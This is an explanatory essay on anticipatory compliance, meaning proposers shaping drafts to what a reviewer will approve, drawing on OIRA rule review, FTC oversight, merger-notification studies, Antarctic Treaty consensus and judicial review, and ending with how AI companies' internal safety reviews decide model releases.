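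Permits suit this test because the Corps makes many similar decisions under the same law while the judges vary. If its decisions change with the judges, and the analysis accounts for local politics and the kinds of projects proposed, the most likely reason is that officials are anticipating review. This is stronger evidence of a reviewer's influence than a bill that changed after a threat, because nobody had to issue a threat and nobody could have added a provision just to trade it away. But the result is an average, so it doesn't identify which landowners would have got a permit under different judges, whereas the drafts of a threatened bill show which provision legislators removed.

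Researchers could study vetoes the same way, by comparing what legislatures pass under American governors with stronger and weaker veto powers. Cameron points out that veto scholars have done surprisingly little of this.

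## How to read a record with no refusals

Suppose the president's office approves forty drinking-water rules in a row. The agency may have wanted the same limits as the office, it may have wanted stricter ones and weakened each rule before filing, or the office may approve whatever it receives. Different causes can leave the same record, which political scientists call observational equivalence. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon describe the extreme case in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, crediting it to Kiewiet and McCubbins. An agency so obedient that its overseers never punish it looks identical to one they cannot control at all.

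Forty more approvals wouldn't help, because all three situations would produce them. A change in the reviewer might, because the three situations then lead to different predictions:

| What changes | The two agree | The agency adjusts in advance | The office approves anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office comes to want weaker limits | Refusals start, or the agency begins to adjust | Proposed limits weaken, with few refusals | Nothing |
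| The office loses its power to refuse | Nothing | Proposed limits get stricter | Nothing |
| The office starts reading drafts closely | Nothing | Little, if the agency already expected a close reading | Refusals start, or the agency begins to adjust |

The clearest test for anticipatory compliance is to remove the reviewer's power to refuse, because only an agency that had been holding back would then change its proposals. The effect should be similar if the reviewer stops paying attention and the agency notices. In practice an agency may agree with its reviewer on most rules and adjust the rest, so a researcher can usually only estimate how much the agency adjusts.

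### The dispute over the Federal Trade Commission

The best-known argument about this problem concerned Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law. Congress didn't approve individual FTC cases, but it could cut the agency's budget, restrict its powers or hold hostile hearings, so the commissioners had similar reasons to anticipate its objections.

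*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that effective congressional control of agencies would look the same as no control. Around 1980 many people believed that agencies like the FTC ran themselves, because Congress rarely held oversight hearings, paid little attention to appointments and budgets, and often knew little about what the agencies did. But if agencies know that Congress rewards those that serve its members' interests and punishes those that don't, Congress seldom has to punish anyone. Weingast and Moran compared hearings to a "club behind the door", which people use less often the better it works.

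Weingast and Moran accepted that rare hearings were consistent with both theories, so they looked for evidence elsewhere. Their full study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), measured the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. From 1964 to 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer law on lending and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses.

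After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank to six members, only two of whom had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the rating of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hearings attacking the FTC as out of control, and over the next two years Congress stopped the agency's most controversial work, including a rule on advertising to children. Weingast and Moran argued instead that the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted, and that it had too many cases under way to change course quickly when the members changed.

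This fits anticipation, with the agency's overseers punishing it only when it failed to adjust, but it also fits simple agreement. Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee and had written much of the law the agency was enforcing. He hardly needed the threat of a hearing to want what the old subcommittee wanted. An independent agency that happened to agree with its old overseers would also have clashed with new ones who disagreed.

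Terry Moe replied in *Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy* (1987). According to Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes that come with a warning about their accuracy, he objected that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows that control is possible but not that anyone should expect it. On this argument, the absence of sanctions proves nothing about control, because an uncontrolled agency would go unsanctioned too.

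Moe also doubted that Congress had much power to punish agencies. Cutting an agency's budget is a poor way to make it enforce a law more vigorously, new legislation is hard to pass, and the president chooses the commissioners. Agencies answer to the White House and its budget office as well as to Congress. In Moe's account, it was President Nixon who changed the FTC, by appointing two successive chairmen to clear out staff who owed their jobs to political patronage. Many in Congress resisted because they valued those jobs. Moe also argued that the statistical results were spurious.

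If Moe was right about Nixon, the FTC's cases may have followed the subcommittee's views without the subcommittee causing the change. It is hard to separate the subcommittee's influence from the president's using thirteen years of one agency's cases. Weingast later moderated the claim in *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, a study of the agency that regulates US financial markets. The paper describes congressional supremacy as an extreme view, argued mainly to show that the opposite extreme, agency dominance, doesn't fit the evidence. Rejecting agency dominance is easier to defend than claiming full congressional control, and it allows for presidential influence.

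### Changing or removing the reviewer

The most common research design follows a proposer through a change of reviewer, such as the turnover of 1977. It works best when little else changes, as in Canes-Wrone's study of wetland permits under more and less liberal judges. Caughey and colleagues point out that such studies tend to cover issues that are already controversial and miss influence behind the scenes. The agency's officials may also have partly caused the change of reviewer, by persuading politicians or helping to replace them.

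Another design compares reviewed bodies with ones that are exempt from review, as Acs and Cameron did using the independent commissions. Exempt bodies that are otherwise similar to the reviewed ones are hard to find.

The two designs are stronger together, when a rule change exempts some proposers from review but not others. This happened with American mergers. A 1976 law required companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Congress wanted to end "midnight mergers", in which rivals combined quietly and were hard to separate by the time the government objected. In February 2001 an amendment raised the notification threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. The legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same, and the agencies could still challenge a smaller deal if they heard about it.

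Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, Wollmann also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers. Filing costs and the state of the economy affect both kinds, but companies in the same industry may be competitors, so they have more to fear from an investigation. Wollmann (2018), in the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, gives these yearly averages:

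| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: completed mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Larger deals: completed mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

The number of small mergers fell by a quarter after the exemption, but mergers were becoming less common generally, so the fall alone doesn't show that the exemption discouraged them. Among newly exempt deals, same-industry mergers rose sharply relative to other mergers, which did not happen among larger deals. Wollmann estimated that the exemption produced about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. The estimate falls to 235 without deals above $150 million, which may be too unlike the small ones to compare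 with them, and to 241 without software companies.

After compulsory notification ended, companies went ahead with hundreds of mergers that they would otherwise have avoided. Almost none of this deterrence was visible in the 13 refusals a year before 2001. The change should have made little difference if companies had proposed only mergers that the agencies liked anyway, or if the agencies had approved everything.

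In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann calls deterrence orders of magnitude more important than enforcement. The size of the difference depends on what counts as enforcement. Blocked mergers are only part of it, because companies usually restructure a merger that the agencies challenge instead of abandoning it. From 1994 to 2011 the agencies took 825 formal actions against mergers, or about 46 a year. The 324 extra mergers are about seven times that number, although they come from only one range of deal sizes.

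In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepted that the new threshold increased merger activity, but not that the extra mergers were harmful. Two companies with the same industry code may not compete at all. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the industry code covered at least 100 times as much business as the market in which the companies fixed prices. Companies might also have avoided notification because they feared the agencies would wrongly challenge a harmless deal, or because review was slow and expensive.

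These objections are about whether the deterrence was good for the public. They are weaker evidence against the idea that companies were thinking ahead, because a company that drops a harmless merger for fear of a mistaken challenge is also anticipating its reviewer. Cost and delay are a stronger objection. An investigation adds far more cost than filing alone, and a same-industry merger is more likely to attract one, so some companies may have been avoiding the investigation itself, even if they expected to win approval in the end.

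Stapp also suggested that companies may have switched from larger targets to exempt ones. If so, same-industry mergers should have become less common among the deals that still needed a filing. Among those worth up to $150 million, Wollmann found almost no change in same-industry mergers relative to others. But deal counts can show only whether companies went ahead, not how many changed a merger's terms before filing to make it acceptable, which is the more typical form of anticipatory compliance.

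Wollmann has since looked for harm in an industry with small local markets, American kidney dialysis. *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of ownership at dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced a sale in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for purchases exempt from reporting, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

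These results answer much of Stapp's objection for dialysis, though not for other industries. They also show that buyers had not removed every problem before filing, since the FTC had to prevent around 300 of the ownership changes.

Exempt companies also had a reason to keep their mergers quiet, since publicity could still bring a challenge. By 2011, mergers with undisclosed prices had risen by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Wollmann attributes this at least partly to companies hiding from the agencies. The 2019 study had left out deals without a published price, which were about 60% of the total. Same-industry mergers had become more common among those deals too, so the study's estimate was probably too low. When review depends on the reviewer finding out about a proposal, some proposers will make it harder to find.

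### No president without a veto

Wollmann could measure the effect of review because Congress had removed it for some mergers and kept it for others. Nobody can measure the total effect of the presidential veto this way, because every president has had it. Cameron calls this the "no institutional variation" problem.

Comparing bills under divided and unified government can overstate the veto's effect, because presidents also influence legislation in other ways. Suppose a Democratic Congress passes moderately liberal bills under a Republican president and very liberal ones under a Democrat. The threat of a Republican veto may have held Congress back, but the Democratic president may also have pushed it further left by drafting bills for it to pass.

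Cameron suggests using theory to make up for the missing comparison. In a model by McCarty, for example, the veto's effect on spending for local projects depends on how many seats the president's party holds in Congress. That number changes often, so researchers could check whether the money moves between districts as the model predicts. Their estimate of the veto's effect would depend on the model being right.

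### When the reviewer holds back

A reviewer may also dislike a proposal, have the power to refuse it, and let it pass anyway. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) distinguish this restraint from accommodation, in which the proposer asks for less so that nobody will object. They study bodies that decide by consensus, where a proposal passes unless a member blocks it. Each member therefore reviews the others' proposals, and can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside.

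In one version of the model, two members take turns making proposals. Each proposal gives the proposer a gain and the other member an equal loss, between 0 and 1. A member who vetoes a proposal loses 0.5 instead, so one who considers only the current proposal will accept a loss of up to 0.5. If a veto would end all useful cooperation, and each member values the next round at 80% of the present one, the member will accept a loss of up to 0.9 because its own turn to propose comes next. A proposal is therefore approved both when the proposer accommodates the other member by asking for 0.5 and when the other member shows restraint by accepting 0.9.

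If the proposer can ask for less, a member may be more willing to veto. The member tolerates 0.9 only because it expects a veto to end cooperation. But after a veto, the next proposer would do better to propose 0.5, which the other would accept, than to propose nothing of substance forever. Once the members realise this, the threat of ending cooperation is no longer credible, and they may go on agreeing, but to proposals of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

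Van Elteren and Kleshnina also trained pairs of simple learning programs to play a related game. In one setting, 95% of the final rounds ended in agreement, but only 0.3% of pairs had learned rules that neither program could gain by breaking in any situation. Most of the weaknesses were in situations the programs seldom met, such as the aftermath of a dispute. The gap was much smaller when the programs started with more optimistic expectations, but frequent agreement can still be poor evidence of what would happen after a refusal.

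Meeting records are sometimes detailed enough to limit the range of possible values for the share of decisions made by apparent consensus. Van Elteren and Kleshnina use this term for a decision that passes with at least one member standing aside. Suppose a body has passed 100 proposals, and the minutes show that someone stood aside on 10 of them and that every member actively supported another 30. The share is then between 10% and 70%. In general, if *M* proposals passed, *D* of them with a documented stand-aside and *E* with documented support from everyone, the share lies between *D*/*M* and 1 − *E*/*M*. If the minutes record only that each proposal passed, the share could be anything from zero to 100%.

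Even a precise figure would not measure hidden opposition, because a member who mildly favours a proposal may also stay silent. An objection to an earlier draft doesn't count as standing aside on the final one, since the revisions may have persuaded the objector.

### Proposals to the Antarctic Treaty meetings

The countries that govern Antarctica by treaty decide by consensus, and their meeting reports record objections and outcomes. Van Elteren and Kleshnina classified 366 working papers submitted since 1991. The meetings adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements (220 of 276) on first submission, but 38% of proposals for new ones. The gap of 42 percentage points shrinks to 28 after adjusting for the period, the subject and how the proposal reached the agenda.

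Much of the difference between revisions and new proposals is delay. In a smaller sample with longer follow-up, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals led to a formal measure within two meetings. The adjusted gap was about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant under some other methods. Only 7% of new proposals ended in recorded disagreement at the first meeting, while 30% went to a later meeting or another body.

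Anticipation could explain the higher rate for revisions. Members have already accepted the existing arrangement, so sponsors of a revision know roughly what will pass and can keep the changes small. In 2025, for instance, China still opposed special protection for emperor penguins as a species, but it co-proposed a revised plan for protecting one colony, which the meeting adopted.

But revisions may pass more often than new proposals for other reasons. Many revisions follow a fixed schedule of reviews, and new proposals may ask for more. Only arrangements that have already passed can be revised, so revisions concern subjects on which agreement was possible before. The records also don't show what the sponsors of a revision would have proposed if nobody could block it. The low adoption rate for new proposals also suggests that anticipation has limits, because sponsors who could predict every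 objection and wanted immediate adoption would have softened those proposals until they passed. Van Elteren and Kleshnina add that they noticed these patterns in the records before measuring them, so the figures illustrate their model but don't test it independently.

Successive drafts give more direct evidence of accommodation. In 2022 China and Russia objected to an American plan to enlarge two protected marine areas. The United States restored the original boundaries, and the treaty meeting adopted the plan in 2024. Supporters of a much larger protected area in the Ross Sea revised their proposal repeatedly from 2012. They met China's concerns in 2015 and Russia's in 2016, and the proposal passed that year. The sponsors of an East Antarctic proposal cut it from seven areas to three, but it was still blocked in 2025.

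These sponsors changed their proposals after hearing objections, so the drafts are clearer evidence of bargaining than of anticipation. The sponsors may already have trimmed or padded the first draft, as with bills in Congress. To tell whether they did either, a researcher would need evidence from before the first submission, such as internal drafts or the sponsors' notes.

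## When silent adjustment weakens the separation of powers

The argument that silent adjustment damages checks and balances has four steps. First, a reviewer whose only power is to refuse ends up influencing what proposers write. Second, nobody else considers the options that proposers drop. Third, because nobody refused those options, nobody has given a reason for rejecting them or answers for their loss. Fourth, the public takes the reviewer's approval for a second independent judgement, although only one body's judgement counted. If all this is right, a government with two bodies can work as if it had only one.

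### From refusing to drafting

The solvent limit ended up at 20 because of what the president's office would accept, so the office influenced the draft without editing it. But the power to veto a rule, on its own, gives little control over what the rule says. The office would have preferred 35 but got 20, which it liked no better than the old limit of 50.

A veto becomes more like a power to draft when the reviewer can also tell the proposer what to write, as OIRA does when it suggests new text. The same can happen when the proposer overestimates the reviewer's demands. Suppose the agency's staff wrongly believe the office will refuse anything stricter than 40. They propose 40 and the office approves it, although both would have preferred 35. Neither side discovers the mistake, because they have no reason to discuss a proposal that was approved.

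### Options that nobody refused

The office never considers the limit of 5, but the public might still see it. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, tells agencies to estimate the effects of alternatives to their costliest rules. These alternatives may include stricter and looser versions, so the agency's published analysis could compare 5 with 20. Readers could ask why the agency had not chosen the stricter limit, but they could not learn from the analysis that the staff had preferred it. The agency also chooses which alternatives to analyse, so it could leave out 5 and pick 15 and 30 instead.

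If the agency itself drops the limit of 5, OIRA doesn't have to write a return letter explaining what is wrong with it. The agency still has to defend 20 in its preamble, and its reasons may be good, but they needn't include the one that decided the choice. Someone who wants the stricter limit then has nobody to challenge about that reason, because the agency can say that the evidence supports 20 and OIRA can truthfully say that it never objected to 5.

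Silent adjustment weakens accountability less when the reviewer's position is public. Voters who heard a president campaign against strict water limits know whom to hold responsible, even without a letter. The loss of accountability is greatest when the proposer learned the reviewer's wishes in private, as in much of OIRA's undocumented informal review.

### One judgement counted as two

Hamilton expected fewer errors to get through when more people examine a measure, but this depends on their judging separately. Suppose the agency and the office each miss 20% of flawed proposals, independently of each other. Of every 100 flawed proposals, the agency lets through 20, the office lets through 4 of those, and those 4 take effect.

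Now suppose the agency stops judging its drafts and only predicts which ones the office will refuse. If it predicts perfectly, it submits exactly the 20 flawed drafts the office would miss, and all 20 take effect.

Reviewers also stop good proposals by mistake. If each body wrongly rejects 10% of sound drafts, again independently, then 100 flawed and 100 sound drafts turn out as follows:

| | Both bodies judge | The agency only predicts the office |
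|---|---|---|
| Drafts submitted to the office | 110 | 110 |
| Refused by the office | 25 | 0 |
| Flawed drafts approved | 4 | 20 |
| Sound drafts approved | 81 | 90 |
| Flawed share of approvals | about 5% | about 18% |

The office receives the same number of drafts in both columns, but the share of flawed rules is nearly four times as high in the right-hand column, where there are no refusals. Anyone who assumes that two bodies judged each rule will trust the approvals in that column far too much. However, it also has nine more sound rules, so a second judgement reduces the number of sound rules as well.

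These figures exaggerate the difference in one respect, because two bodies that read the same studies and hire people with the same training will tend to miss the same flaws. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of flawed drafts that gets past both is 4% plus 16% times ρ. When ρ is 0.5, that share is 12%, so an agency that switches to prediction raises it by 8 points instead of 16.

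An agency can also predict the office's decisions while keeping its own standards. If it withholds every draft that it thinks is flawed or expects the office to refuse, only 4 flawed drafts in 100 get through and the office still refuses nothing. Anticipation therefore doesn't make error rates worse unless the agency gives up its own judgement, which it might do gradually. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an agency that has to do more work its reviewer can see does less of the work its reviewer can't see, and the remaining flaws may be in that unseen work.

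### Legislatures that leave the constitution to judges

The nineteenth-century American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer thought that courts had weakened legislators' judgement. He complained that legislators filled their minds with "mere legality" at the expense of justice, and felt little responsibility even for legality: "if we are wrong, they say, the courts will correct it."

*Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation* (Tushnet, 1995) distinguishes two ways judicial review can affect legislators. Policy distortion occurs when judicial review leads them to choose a less effective policy because it is easier to defend in court, even though the constitution would also allow a more effective one. Democratic debilitation occurs when legislators ignore the constitution because they count on judges to strike down whatever violates it.

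One problem is that legislators take the courts too seriously, and the other is that they take their own constitutional views too lightly. Tushnet points out that the same legislature can have both. Its members might give too little thought to whether a welfare reform is constitutional, and too much weight to the Supreme Court's rulings when they write a law on sexually explicit material online.

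Distortion is a form of anticipatory compliance, whereas under debilitation the legislature adjusts nothing. Either can leave the court as the only body that judges whether bills are constitutional. With the error rates above, 20 of every 100 unconstitutional bills end up in force whether the legislature predicts the court perfectly or passes all 100. The court strikes down none in the first case and 80 in the second. A long list of refusals can therefore also come from a proposer that has stopped judging its own proposals. In the United States, more than 20 of the 100 bills would probably survive, because federal courts rule only on laws that someone challenges.

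Distortion is hard to tell from ordinary obedience to a constitution. If only judges may decide what a constitution means, legislators who draft to suit the judges are keeping within the law. Tushnet concludes that distortion is possible only if legislators are entitled to constitutional views that differ from the judges'. Whether an adjustment counts as damage therefore depends on whether the proposer was entitled to its own view.

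Tushnet's main evidence on distortion is Alec Stone Sweet's research on the French Constitutional Council. Tushnet offers two French examples in which distortion might have occurred, so they clarify the idea more than they show how common distortion is.

Tushnet considered two possible remedies and was convinced by neither. Thayer wanted courts to strike down only laws whose invalidity was beyond rational dispute, so that legislators would have to think for themselves, but Tushnet suspected that some distortion might remain. Canada's constitution has a "notwithstanding clause" that lets legislatures override certain rights. Some American scholars hoped it would allow active courts and vigorous legislatures to coexist, but Tushnet judged that in practice it had not.

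### Why a reviewer who cannot judge may refuse

*The Cherry-Picking Trap*, by Ali and colleagues, shows why a reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal might reject it, though critics of high approval rates often assume the reviewer will approve it. In the paper's model, the proposer sees several workable options and submits one. The reviewer doesn't know what the others were and may be unable to evaluate the one it receives.

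In the main example, the proposer has eight options. Each is worth some amount *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the reviewer, and the status quo is worth 0 to both. The values of *x* are random, with an average of 1 and small values more likely than large ones. About 86% of options have *x* below 2 and so benefit both sides. A reviewer who knew that someone had drawn an option at random would approve it unread.

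But the proposer picks the option it likes best rather than a random one. With eight options, its favorite has an average *x* of about 2.7, which would leave the reviewer 0.7 worse off than the status quo. A reviewer who could never judge proposals would therefore refuse all of them. With three options or fewer, the same reviewer would approve everything, because the proposer has so little to choose from.

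Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the reviewer can evaluate the proposal, and the proposer doesn't know whether it can. An informed reviewer approves only what benefits it. An uninformed reviewer approves about 17% of the time in equilibrium, because neither always approving nor always refusing would be stable. If it always approved, the proposer would submit its preferred but harmful proposals so often that the reviewer would do better to refuse. If it always refused, only informed reviewers would ever approve, so the proposer would submit nothing harmful and an uninformed reviewer would do better to approve.

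That much scepticism leads the proposer to submit something that benefits both sides in 84% of cases. Yet only 34% of proposals pass because, although informed reviewers approve the good ones, uninformed reviewers refuse most of what they see. The proposer is usually practising anticipatory compliance by choosing its favourite among the options that an informed reviewer would accept. It gets little credit for this because the reviewer can't see what it gave up.

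Both sides would gain if the reviewer could trust the selection:

| How someone selects the option | Proposer's average gain | Reviewer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer commits to options that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Someone picks at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer would even do better by giving up its choice altogether.

A reviewer's ignorance therefore can't by itself explain a near-perfect approval rate. A reviewer that knew it was ignorant and that the proposer had many options would often refuse. One that approves almost everything may have failed to ask why the proposer chose this proposal over another. It may also consider the consequences of refusal too serious, a possibility the model leaves out, or it may be better informed than critics think.

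Better information can greatly raise the approval rate without improving the proposals. In the example, once the reviewer has about a two in three chance of being informed, it can safely approve everything when it is uninformed, because the proposer is too likely to be caught if it submits something harmful. Nearly 90% of proposals then pass, but the proposer still submits something harmful in 16% of cases. About 6% of approved proposals are harmful, the same share as when only 34% passed. In this range, the approval rate measures how far the reviewer can trust the proposer and does not measure whether approved proposals are getting better.

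Seeing a second option doesn't always help either. If the proposer has to submit two of its eight options, it can pair one that suits both sides with one that suits only itself. An informed reviewer approves the first, but an uninformed reviewer might pick the second by mistake, so it refuses both, and the approval rate falls to about a quarter. The reviewer still gains on average, because an informed one more often has something worth approving. With many options, the proposer would have to submit about 37% of them before an uninformed reviewer would be willing to choose one.

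In the model, the two sides meet only once, which is one of its limits as an account of government. But an agency that submits rules to OIRA every month can lose its reputation by cherry-picking, which should make OIRA more willing to trust it.

### The case for quiet prevention

Defenders of silent adjustment argue that a check exists to stop bad decisions, and that refusing them is only one way to do that. A proposer who never submits a bad plan spares everyone the work of considering it. Wollmann's work on mergers is the best evidence that this kind of prevention can happen on a large scale and, at least for dialysis patients, be worth having.

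Open conflict can also do harm. If the solvent agency files 5 and the office returns it, people go on drinking water at 50 while the two sides argue. Sometimes the two sides never reach an agreement. Ali and colleagues give the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson negotiated without consulting the Senate. Senators suspected that its collective security clause was meant to move power from Congress to the president. Wilson refused to rewrite the clause, which deepened their suspicion, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1919. Ali and colleagues suggest that senators might have been less suspicious if Wilson had involved them in designing it.

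Early advice can also improve a proposal while the proposer is still willing to change it. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a proposer gains from teaching the reviewer to understand its proposals, as long as the reviewer starts out poorly informed. If finding good options takes effort, the proposer also works harder when it expects a reviewer who can recognise them.

These are strong replies to the claim that a lack of refusals proves failure, but they are weaker against the worry about lost judgement. Deterring a merger is a gain if the regulator was right to oppose it, but a mistaken reviewer deters proposals just as effectively. The office's veto would have kept out a limit of 5 even if 5 had been the best limit. A desk officer who suggested 20 by telephone in March is partly reviewing their own advice when they approve 20 in June. Early contact can therefore improve the draft while making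 the later approval less informative.

### When each side is right

Quiet prevention strengthens a check when the reviewer is good at detecting the errors the proposer tends to make. Companies have an interest in mergers that reduce competition, and antitrust agencies examine mergers for that effect. Adjustment is more dangerous when the reviewer tends to miss the serious errors. For instance, an environmental agency that writes rules only to satisfy OIRA could neglect harm that is hard to price.

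The effect also depends on whether the proposer still forms its own judgment. The solvent agency can ask which limit best protects people, and then separately ask what the office will approve. If its staff record the first answer, they know how much protection is lost to the review and can push for 5 when the office changes. If new staff learn only that 20 passes, there may eventually be no one left at the agency who knows it ever held another view.

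The harm a refusal does depends on the policy it leaves in place. A compromise today may be worth more than a reasoned refusal next year if the existing policy is dangerous. But when the existing policy is tolerable, a refusal does little harm, and a reviewer who never refuses deprives other proposers, courts and voters of a written reason they could examine.

### Independent agencies under White House review

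In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which put independent regulatory agencies under OIRA review, including the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress had designed these agencies to keep some distance from the president, and most have several commissioners, often from both parties. The agencies had to comply fully by 21 April 2025. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks.

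Clark's detailed instructions to the agencies make quiet adjustment more likely. Under them, agencies should talk to OIRA before submitting a rule, ideally in regular meetings, because early coordination makes a quick review more likely. Return letters are usually a "last-case resort". While OIRA is reviewing a draft, the agency may not publish it unless a statute requires publication, and commissioners should not reveal its substance when they comment on a vote. Clark also expected agencies to raise objections to each other's rules through OIRA. These objections would probably replace the comments agencies used to file in public.

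The order of decisions can change too. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026) explains that the SEC's commissioners vote on a proposed rule after OIRA has finished reviewing it. Under Clark's guidance, a commission that then changes the substance has to send the rule back to OIRA. A commissioner who wants a stricter version is therefore asking colleagues to accept another review, and it is easier to vote for the text OIRA has already cleared. Another review can take up to 90 days, although Mondaq's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals For OIRA Review* (2026) notes that reviews of SEC proposals have generally been shorter.

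Some of the process remains visible. After a rule is published, anyone can ask OIRA for the draft the agency first submitted and for written correspondence between senior officials. A researcher could compare that draft with the final text, but would miss whatever the agency changed before submitting the draft, after the earlier conversations that Clark recommends.

Clark defends the order by arguing that unelected officials should be accountable to an elected president, and that review keeps rules lawful, consistent with the president's priorities and worth their cost. The Supreme Court accepted much of the constitutional theory behind this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired two Democratic FTC commissioners because their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, although a statute allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026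 the Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction violated the separation of powers, because the FTC exercises executive power and the president must control those who exercise it.

The case was about firing commissioners and did not decide whether OIRA may review their rules, but it affects Tushnet's question of who is entitled to an opinion. If the FTC's power belongs to the president, a commissioner who adjusts a rule to suit the White House is a subordinate following a superior, and the separation of powers loses no independent judgement it was meant to have. On the other view, Congress gave these agencies their powers on the understanding that they would be independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that both the dissent and Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suggested that Congress might never have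 granted such broad authority without that independence.

The ruling also makes Clark's confidentiality rules harder to defend. The Supreme Court argued, quoting Hamilton, that a single executive makes it clear who is to blame for a bad measure, while divided control tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility." That is a good argument for letting presidents overrule agencies openly. But when an agency adjusts a rule in private and its commissioners adopt the changes in a single vote, as Clark advises, the public can't tell whether the president, OIRA or the commission chose the result.

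Evidence of changed behaviour is only suggestive so far. *Inside Trump's Takeover of the American Regulatory Machine*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in Mint, cites administration officials who said the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, regularly briefs Trump and senior aides on decisions before making them. Mignon Clyburn never spoke to President Obama during the more than five months she led the FCC under him. Companies have changed their approach too. United Airlines pitched a purchase of American Airlines to Trump, partly because it thought White House support would improve its chances of approval. Trump said publicly that he didn't like the idea, and United dropped it within a week. The plan had always been a long shot, so his comment may not have been the only reason.

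None of this isolates the effect of the order. Carr told the Journal that listening to Trump leads to basically the same position as reading 50 years of FCC case law, which sounds more like agreement than fear. Contact with the president also doesn't always change a decision. According to people familiar with one call, a friend of Trump's asked the FTC's chairman to block or penalise an advertising merger, and the chairman refused while Trump was on the line. The friend disputes that account. Commissioners who have watched colleagues lose their jobs also have reason to anticipate the president's wishes, whether or not OIRA reviews their rules.

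Some officials and lawyers doubted that the order would work as written. Two days after Trump signed it, Mark Christie, then chairman of the federal energy regulator, said it mostly collected "past practices that have been going on for years," according to Jenner & Block's *Recent Executive Actions on Agency Independence* (2025). In Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025), the Harvard law professor Sharon Block expected that OIRA's informal methods would be hard to fit to the commissions' more structured procedures.

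The order could eventually allow a better test. Acs and Cameron used the independent commissions as their comparison group because OIRA did not review them. Researchers can now compare the commissions' rules before and after April 2025, but the firings and new appointments came at nearly the same time, and most agencies that might have served as a new comparison group are now also under review.

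## Safety reviews inside AI companies

Before an AI company releases a new model, the team that wants the release usually has to persuade a committee or an executive inside the company that the model is safe enough. If the reviewer refuses, the model stays unreleased. Companies have disclosed very few internal refusals and almost no early drafts of their risk assessments, so most claims that teams adjust their proposals in advance are inferred from dates, changes of wording and the accounts of a few outside reviewers.

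### Who can stop a release

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for these decisions, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The roles below come mainly from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and a Google report on responsible AI (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
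|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the safety case | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The model's team, once it reaches certain capability levels |
| Who reviews it | Other staff, whose feedback goes to the decision-makers | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | A Launch Review forum |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The Launch Review forum |
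| The board's part | Usually hears afterwards | A committee oversees decisions and can delay a release | Some directors sit on a council that complements the launch reviews |

Anthropic publishes redacted Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so a release can fall between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, still has to approve relevant deployment decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, normally receive a report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them.

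At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends safeguards, but company leaders can reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can still delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

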